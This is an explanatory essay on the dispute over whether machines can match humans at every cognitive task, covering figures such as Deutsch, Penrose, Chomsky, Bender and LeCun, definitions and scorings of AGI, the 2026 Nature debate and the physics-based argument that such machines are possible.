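# Will machines match humans at every cognitive task? The dispute between physicists and linguists

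## What is in dispute, and who holds which view

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches or exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. These are tasks that are hard because they require perceiving, remembering, reasoning, deciding or communicating, rather than bodily strength. Researchers have argued for about seventy-five years over whether such a machine can exist, and the argument became public once chatbots could hold a conversation. Physicists have come to represent the side that thinks AGI is possible and linguists the side that doesn't, but several of the best-known people in the dispute don't fit these labels.

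Put simply, the physicists argue that a brain is matter obeying known laws, so a machine can do what a brain does. The linguists argue that predicting text is not thinking, so machines that predict text are not on their way to matching humans. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns what the laws of nature allow and the second concerns where one kind of technology leads. Someone in 1850 could have said correctly that heavier-than-air flight was possible, since birds manage it, and that no improvement to the balloon would achieve it.

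Prominent figures on each side leave room for the other. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argued that such machines are possible in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in shortened form. Deutsch argues from the universality of computation, the principle that whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate as finely as anyone likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". That is a large proviso, since a computer that needed a billion years per sentence would satisfy it. On the other side, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) attacked the idea that chatbots are a first glimmer of AGI in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, but still wrote of the arrival of such minds, "That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking".

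### Three claims

So the question needs splitting. The *possibility claim* is that no law of nature or logic forbids a machine that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. The *feasibility claim* is that people can build one with data, computing power and knowledge that they can actually obtain. A *forecast* gives a date by which such a machine will exist, and a probability. The three nest inside one another, since a machine that exists by 2040 must have been buildable, and a buildable machine must be possible. For anyone with consistent beliefs, then:

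P(exists by a given date) ≤ P(feasible) ≤ P(possible)

The inequalities limit how high the forecast's probability can be, but not how low. A person can consistently give 99% to the claim that machines could match humans at every cognitive task and 1% to the claim that they will do so by 2040. A successful argument against possibility would refute all three claims, while an argument against a forecast doesn't affect the other two.

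The feasibility claim is also ambiguous. "Nobody can build this" might mean that no obtainable method would work, or only that making present language models bigger wouldn't. Many people assert the second and would reject the first.

Both opening sentences also skip a step. The physicist must assume that a computer can follow the laws that govern brains, which at least one famous physicist denies. The linguist, having observed that text prediction is not thinking, must add that some cognitive tasks require the kind of thinking the machine lacks, because a pocket calculator multiplies better than any human without thinking about numbers. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull do claim that the differences between these programs and human reasoning place significant limits on what the programs can do. The physicist and philosopher Sean Carroll (2023) agrees that language models do not think as people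 do, but he concludes that it is surprisingly easy to mimic the way humans talk without thinking like them. The same may be true of other tasks, though nobody can say in advance which ones.

### What a language model is

The dispute centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its design is based on brain cells, though only "very, very vaguely", as Carroll says. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. A large model has billions of weights or more. They start out random, so an untrained network given "The capital of Norway is" rates "Oslo" no higher than "teaspoon". In training, developers run the network on real text, check what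 probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made *p* larger. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The procedure minimises the average of −log *p*, a penalty that is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

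People disagree about how much language models learn from predicting the next word. Nobody types in the rules of grammar or the capitals of Europe, so a network learns whatever it knows of them because doing so lowers its penalty for wrong predictions. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction a special task because doing it well demands considerable knowledge of the world. Carroll argued in 2023 that language models do not model the world at all, but acknowledged that researchers in the field were split.

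Prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better and partly on problems that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. This training strengthens whatever led to success. Because it rewards good answers rather than likely ones, "text prediction" describes the early training accurately but the finished product less so. Any argument based on how these systems learn has to take both stages into account.

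An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A user sets a goal, and the model writes a command, such as to run a search or a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the job is finished or has failed. Naismith's (2025) Oxford slides, *Where the AI future happens*, list example tasks such as booking a sunny holiday, investing someone's savings and protecting a ship against attack. Agents complicate the linguist's sentence further, because a proof that a text predictor cannot do long multiplication without tools would show little about what it can do with a calculator.

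### Physicists who doubt, linguists who don't

The professional labels are inaccurate. They imply that physicists expect the current line of work to produce AGI, but three of the best-known physicists to have spoken on it did not.

Deutsch is the clearest case. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI must be possible, but that the field had made no progress in six decades because nobody understood how people create new explanations. Deutsch thought the missing piece was philosophical and might be a single idea. Language models have not changed this view. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode from September 2025, Deutsch said that they were very useful and had perhaps doubled the speed of Deutsch's own writing, but that their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Deutsch said a sign of progress would be a book or paper, not a machine, and that it would explain what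 general intelligence is well enough for someone to write the program. The position is consistent but hard to test, since no performance by a language model, however good, would count as a sign of progress.

As a physicalist, Carroll sees nothing in human reasoning that a computer could not in principle duplicate. In November 2023, he called claims that AGI was anywhere close "completely wrong", but said he had no technical expertise in AI and was willing to change his mind. GPT-4 was the state of the art then, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would say about the systems of 2026.

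Roger Penrose, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, is an exception to the pattern. Penrose (2019), in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, holds that conscious understanding arises from physical law but is not computation, because some physical events cannot be computed. Read strictly, this view rules out conscious understanding in computers but not in some other device that used the same physics. Penrose does not seem to expect such a device, since Fink (2020), in *Roger Penrose’s singular mind*, reports that he doubts AGI will ever happen.

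Linguists and cognitive scientists do not all dispute the same thing. Chomsky and colleagues object to a method. They make a conditional claim, that the understanding AI promises will not and cannot come while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects to a method, and he proposes a replacement. His *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which grew partly out of a debate with the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, is subtitled "Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that he thinks the goal is reachable. In a 2026 newsletter post, *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, Marcus argues for world models (explicit internal accounts of how things are and behave) and for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules.

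In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues call the idea that cognition is a form of computation a useful tool, so they do not dispute the physicist's starting point. But they argue that building a system with human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time any method needs grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. In a passage that Bjarnason (2023) quotes in a work of the same title, they call any system of the next few decades "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

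Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, mostly declines to answer the question. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also calls the premise that learning and intelligence are computable an "unfounded assumption", which asks for an argument without asserting that the premise is false. The linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger also reject the terms of the debate. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), they argue that comparing AI with an individual's intelligence leaves out something essential about human intelligence.

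Other linguists take the opposite side. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. One of the four authors, Leon Bergen, is an associate professor of linguistics and computer science at UC San Diego, according to Johnson, writing for the university.

| Person | Possible? | Buildable? | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
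| David Deutsch, physicist | Yes | Yes, after a new theory of intelligence; not through language models | No date; saw no sign of it in 2025 | Oxford Martin School; Sana |
| Sean Carroll, physicist | Yes, in principle | Left open | Not close, as of 2023 | Carroll |
| Roger Penrose, physicist | Not for a computer | Not by computation | Doubts it will ever happen | Penrose; Fink |
| Noam Chomsky, linguist | Allows that it may be | Not while programs like ChatGPT dominate | No date; "not yet" in 2023 | Chomsky and colleagues |
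| Emily Bender, linguist | Calls the premise unfounded | Rejects the terms of the question | Rejects any claim that it must come | Bender |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Does not contest it | Not by scale alone; favours hybrid systems | None given | Marcus |
| Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientist | Does not contest cognition as computation | No, intractable | Not in the next few decades | van Rooij and colleagues; Bjarnason |
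| Leon Bergen, linguist | Yes | Yes | Already here in 2026 | Chen and colleagues |

Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker hold similar views on whether machines could match humans at every cognitive task, despite their different professions. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in *Life 3.0* (2017) that intelligence is substrate-independent, meaning that the same computation can run on neurons, silicon or any other suitable material. Pinker, a psychologist best known for work on language, wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that thinking is a kind of computation.

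### From Turing to the museum stage

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened the modern argument in 1950 by calling the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replacing it with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In a 1955 funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth, John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender locates the unfounded assumption in that sentence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied to the early enthusiasts, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for the situation, which no list of rules captures. The programs he was criticizing did consist largely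 of hand-written rules. Neural networks instead learn from examples, and Chomsky unintentionally played a part in their history. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, recalls reading a debate between Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget as a student in the 1980s and concluding that Chomsky's case for an inborn capacity for language could not be true. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the dispute to a mass audience.

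More recently, on March 25, 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California over whether language models really understand. Bender and her co-authors had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such models in 2021, and Bubeck was lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in one of them. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the models train only on the form of words, and that a chatbot makes sense to us because we supply the meaning ourselves. She argued that the claim that it understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including training data that companies do not hide. Bubeck replied that understanding is in the eye of the beholder and that one can judge it only by probing a system in conversation to see how deep it goes.

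Bubeck and Bender were closer on some points than the event's billing suggested. Neither took benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems developers use to compare models, as proof of understanding. When the moderator asked about AGI, Bubeck called it plausible and Bender objected to the assumption that it must lie in the future, which are compatible answers. They spent most of the evening discussing understanding, which bears on whether machines will match humans at every task only if some of the tasks require it.

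Eighteen months later, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026. As Musser pointed out, AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others the systems still lacked essential faculties.

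## What "all tasks" means

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same about the release of Astra: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), so it is hard to say whether they were right. Whether machines match humans "at all cognitive tasks" depends on how many tasks "all" covers, which humans they have to match, and whether a single machine has to do every task.

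Few people who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean a system that can do every task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means one that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions. "Most" is a much weaker requirement than "pretty much any", and OpenAI's definition covers economically valuable work rather than cognitive tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered a cruder standard, $100 billion in profit, but Brockman has since said that their agreement no longer depends on the term, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

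The humans in the comparison can be typical people, the best experts, or everyone together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. A machine could meet that standard even if it drafted worse contracts than any good lawyer. The same machine might be worse than the best expert in every field, though no living person would match its range. "Everyone together" is vaguer. It could mean the best person for each task, or what people achieve jointly, such as running a hospital, which no individual can do. The paper uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour obsolete.

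A group at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade general systems by skill, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes. If a low enough grade counts as AGI, it already exists. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved generality, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality is separate from cleverness, and that the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

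"All tasks" also leaves open whether one machine must do them all or several can share them. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done together. If several machines can share the tasks, someone or something still has to decide which machine does which. If a person decides, part of the intelligence is the person's, but if a program does so reliably, there is little reason to deny that the program and the machines it directs are one system.

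### A machine that wins at 97 tasks out of 100

Suppose a machine outperforms typical adults at 97 of 100 tasks. It fails at a visual puzzle, at repairing a leaking pipe in a house it has never seen, and at testifying in court as an eyewitness.

| Standard | Does the machine qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Every cognitive task, taken literally | No | The visual puzzle is enough |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any" cognitive task | Yes | The wording leaves room for a few exceptions |
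| Chen and colleagues: "almost all" cognitive tasks | Yes | The same, and they set bodily skill aside |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Unclear | How much paid work resembles the pipe repair |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a score of 100% | No | The puzzle; their tests cover neither plumbing nor testimony |
| Replacement AI | No | It includes physical work, and typical adults are not the competition |

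The failure on the puzzle is the most trivial of the three, but it is enough to disqualify the machine under the strictest definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues give visual reasoning 2 points out of 100 and reserve "AGI" for a score of 100%, so a machine that failed only at visual reasoning would score 98% and not qualify.

Repairing a pipe is only partly a cognitive task. Finding the leak takes perception and reasoning, but turning the wrench does not count as cognitive. If a machine can't do the repair, one could find out why by giving it a camera and a clumsy human assistant. If it can talk the assistant through the job, its difficulty was physical. If it sends the assistant to the wrong wall, it has failed at a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of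 human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they thereby dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the theory of human intelligence they started from.

The figure of 97 also depends on which tasks are on the list. The list has one entry for pipe repair. If it had also included rewiring a lamp, patching a roof and lifting a patient out of bed, the same machine would have scored lower. OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" gives no clear result for the same reason, because it depends on how one divides the economy into tasks and what each is worth.

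### Tasks that need a human being

Machines fail at testifying in a different way. A court wants an eyewitness who was there, can take an oath, and can be punished for lying. A machine with a camera might have been there and might describe the robbery better than any bystander, but as things stand, the court would treat its record as an exhibit and would not accept the machine as a witness.

A machine can't testify as an eyewitness because it lacks legal standing, which isn't a cognitive ability. A Nobel laureate who was at home during a robbery can't testify as an eyewitness either, but only because the laureate didn't see it, and nobody would take that as a sign of low intelligence. An examiner could fairly test a machine on the cognitive abilities an eyewitness needs, such as watching, remembering and answering hostile questions. Voting and consenting to one's own surgery also require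 a status that machines don't have. Such tasks don't count against a machine when the question is whether it matches human cognition. They do count when the question is whether machines will take over all human work, since people may keep paying for a human priest however well a machine preaches.

The cases are harder when people disagree about why a human is needed. Some clients would refuse any therapist who isn't human, which is a preference about the therapist's status. Others think a therapist who has never felt grief will do the job worse. That is a claim about ability, and trials could test it by comparing how patients fare.

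*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about claims of the second kind. Respondents judged whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience, meaning the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought so for any task on the list.

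A person who believes that therapy takes feeling may also expect machines that feel, so this result doesn't measure what people think AI will be able to do. Only respondents who think both that therapy needs subjective experience and that machines will never have it must conclude that no machine will match a human therapist. The public's median probability was 60% that AI will have subjective experience by 2100 and 25% that it never will. The researchers' medians were 70% and 10%.

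### Whether people are general

The definitions so far all take human beings as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun thinks this is a mistake. In December 2025 Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. LeCun argued his side at length two months later in the paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and others.

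Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival and left them unable to notice the rest. Moravec's paradox is that some tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard to program, while some they find hard, such as chess, are easy to program. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet it isn't very hard to write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

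They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally, no method of searching for solutions does better than any other, and a similar result holds for learning. For example, somebody writes down three binary digits, shows a learner the first two and asks for the third. If the learner sees 00, the full string is either 000 or 001, so either guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens after 01, 10 and 11. Whatever rule the learner follows, it gets exactly four of the eight possible strings right. A rule that continues the pattern does no better than one that breaks it, because for every string in which the pattern continues there is another in which it breaks.

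The result depends on counting all eight strings equally. If strings like 000 turn up more often than strings like 001, as they would in a world with any regularity, a learner that expects patterns will outperform one that doesn't. Researchers call this kind of built-in expectation an inductive bias, and every successful learner has one, including people.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that require a system to do anything computable. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This second argument is less decisive than it sounds, because tasks can share skills. Learning to read, for example, helps with both law and cookery. They concede that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete.

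The definition that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence is a precise one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A high score therefore doesn't require equal success everywhere, and the equal weighting behind No Free Lunch is absent. Goldfeder and colleagues still judge the definition infeasible, since no finite system could be strong across so vast a range. There is another difficulty, which is that no general method exists for computing K, so nobody can work out the exact score of a machine or of a person.

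Hassabis makes the weaker claim that human brains are general in the way a Turing machine is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible had nearly the same proviso, but Hassabis's claim depends on it even more. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Kenny Easwaran made a related point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, saying that a universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, and that being slow may itself be a way of being less intelligent.

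LeCun seems to have the better argument about actual human beings, but that doesn't show that machines won't match them. If people can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks, a machine has to cover only that fraction, which makes people easier to match. Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions limited to human tasks mainly because they think "general" is the wrong word. They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This goal covers a wider range of tasks than AGI, but it differs chiefly in measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, whereas most definitions measure what it can already do.

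The paper advises against building one AI to fold both our proteins and our laundry, because with equal resources a specialist will usually beat a generalist. That may well be true, but a machine doesn't need to be the best possible protein folder to match a human at predicting how proteins fold. A generalist could therefore lose to every specialist program and still be AGI.

### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's Einstein

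Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the blog of Scott Aaronson, who works on quantum computing. Pinker proposed to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. Pinker expected no all-purpose algorithm, "just better and better gadgets". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the phrase "human-level intelligence", arguing that it covers a tangle of related abilities rather than one thing.

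Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, so he gave an example: a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, such a program could exist, because in the worst case it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If it could also talk with sped-up versions of von Neumann and Jane Austen, humans would soon have little intellectual work left to lead. Aaronson concluded that because something almost anyone would call superintelligent can exist in principle, whether people can build it is a question of engineering, not philosophy.

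Pinker disagreed. "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein," he wrote, citing quantum physics and Einstein's plan for a world government, and a machine that produced such plans in seconds would be no wiser for it. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster hardly helps, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson replied in the comments that Pinker had changed the example. The program simulates Einstein, so it already has his talent for finding shortcuts among theories before it is sped up. That rebuts the point about search but not the one about experiments, and Aaronson had already said that his Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to report back.

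AGI in the strict sense doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, which Pinker rightly says nobody has. If a machine's results on a hundred tasks are m₁ to m₁₀₀ and a person's are h₁ to h₁₀₀, the machine matches the person when mᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every i. That requires a way to judge each task, but no way to compare one task with another. Weakening "every" to "most", or adding up the results, requires deciding how much a poem counts relative to a proof, and no fact about minds determines that. Pinker's objection is therefore most damaging to claims that a machine is, say, 57% of the way to AGI.

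### Scoring the machine

That is the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. His co-authors include Tegmark and Marcus, who disagree about where language models lead but agreed on this way to score them. The method comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which is based on a century of mental tests. Psychologists looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and took each group to reflect a broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities for machines and made each worth ten points.

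| Ability area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

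GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, which covers school subjects up to calculus, and zero for storing new memories. The memory tests include recalling the next day whom one met and what they talked about. Developers partly compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness and fails on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

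They warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would be like a brilliant person with amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds that worry into the arithmetic with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the area scores as fractions, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½ it gets 49%. The score approaches zero as p does, because the single zero for memory pulls the whole score down. Averaging over a range of values of p puts GPT-5 at about 24%. These scores all come from the same results, and they differ because p determines how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

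*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists other choices implicit in the tests: how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the areas, and what memory a system may use during testing. The ten abilities are also based on how skills vary together among people, and there is no guarantee that skills vary together the same way in machines. A person who can follow a calculus lecture can almost certainly remember it the next day, but one could not assume the same of GPT-5. The top score is higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not an ordinary college education, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

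The 57% score is also old, because it belongs to GPT-5, a model more than a year behind those of December 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's official page.

### The argument in *Nature*

Four months after Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores, Chen and colleagues wrote in their *Nature* comment that language models already had general intelligence. As Johnson explains, they first ruled out requirements that no individual meets, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every field, and said that a general intelligence need not resemble or surpass a human one. They then sorted the evidence into tiers rather than awarding points. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The next tier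 is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of changing the meaning of the term. The three say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new and varied environments, not success on a set of tests. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the phrase in 1997 in an article on military technology, and Legg independently suggested it a few years later as a book title, according to Huxiu. But an appeal to the original meaning can't settle much, because Gubrud, who coined the term, thinks AGI is already here, as reported in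 Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

Their objection to the tests is better. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman once passed for human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose mistakes the judges forgave. Developers now have a financial interest in benchmark results and sometimes train on material close to the test questions, and models that score well can do worse when the questions change slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry and recommend rewording the questions. These problems justify wider testing, but they give no reason to think that wider tests would fail to detect general ability.

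Chen and colleagues also argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, yet nobody credits a pigeon with flexible reasoning. It isn't clear that this example helps them, because we deny pigeons flexible reasoning on the evidence of behaviour too: they fail at so much else. They also cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news outlets. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people held back while the models tended to answer confidently. This is also a difference in behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as answers would detect it.

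Tim Maudlin took the point about mechanism further in a comment at Daily Nous. He imagined a table, larger than the visible universe, that lists a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any written test, he argued, without being intelligent at all. This is hard to answer as an argument about the word "intelligence", but whether machines will match people at every task is a different question. A machine that worked like Maudlin's table would match people at every task that consists of typing. Mechanism matters to that question as a clue to how a machine will cope with tasks nobody has tried it on yet.

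The critics also list abilities that current models lack, including lasting goals of their own, reliability over long projects, and independence from the people who set up and check their work. Chen and colleagues concede the point about goals but deny that it matters. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked, and that an oracle whose answers were always accurate would still be intelligent. That may be true, but some cognitive tasks consist of noticing what needs doing before anyone asks, and an oracle fails at those. Part of the critics' list is now less convincing. They played down AI proofs of open problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure rather than deep, but that objection doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes.

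Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues regard profit and efficiency as possible results of intelligence, not as part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. A capable machine may also earn little while firms are still working out how to use it.

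The weakest part of the *Nature* comment is its treatment of the body. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a general intelligence to move and act is a human-centred bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that their own definition of AGI is human-centred, because it requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien may not meet the definition, however intelligent it is.

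## The argument from physics that such a machine is possible

The physicists' argument starts from brains, not from any existing machine, so it was as good or as bad in 1950 as it is now. It has three premises:

1. Physical processes in the brain and body produce human cognition.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical process as accurately as anyone likes.
3. How well a system performs a task depends only on its pattern of inputs and outputs, and a simulation can reproduce that pattern.

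Therefore, a machine can match any human performance.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the critics don't agree on which. Penrose rejects premise 2. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also reject it, but for different reasons from his. People who think cognition needs a living body usually doubt premise 3. The philosopher John Searle, a famous critic of claims about thinking machines, could accept all three.

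### Brains as physical things

Anaesthetic gases make people unconscious until they wear off. A stroke can take away a person's speech and leave the rest of the mind largely intact. A dualist, who holds that the mind is not physical, can explain both effects by saying that the brain only receives signals from the mind, as a radio receives a broadcast, and that the gas or the stroke disrupts reception. But those signals would have to make neurons fire, which means moving charged atoms across cell membranes, and physiologists have found no atoms there that move without a physical cause.

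Few critics of the argument reject it on dualist grounds. Even Dreyfus, who spent decades attacking AI, wrote that "we have every reason to suppose" that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry. The premise also doesn't require physics to explain why pain hurts. Someone can find consciousness a complete mystery and still accept all that the argument requires, which is that physical events in the body determine which words come out of a person's mouth.

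### Turing's tape and Deutsch's principle

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He and the logician Alonzo Church proposed, in different terms, that such a device can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite rules. This is the Church–Turing thesis. Turing also showed that a single device, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that device. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

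The thesis is about following rules, not about physical objects such as waterfalls or brains, so the physicist needs a further claim about what matter can do. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include any object on which someone could do an experiment. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original, even statistically. A computer works by finite means if it operates in steps, only a finite part of it changes at each step, and someone could write its rules down in full.

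Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) illustrates the principle with a person multiplying on an abacus and a silicon chip running a flight simulator, which have little in common except that the same physical laws govern both. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, says that most educated adults believe the principle without realizing it, since nobody is surprised to hear that engineers have simulated a new aircraft on a computer. But he calls the principle deceptively obvious and treats it as an unsolved problem for physicists and computer scientists.

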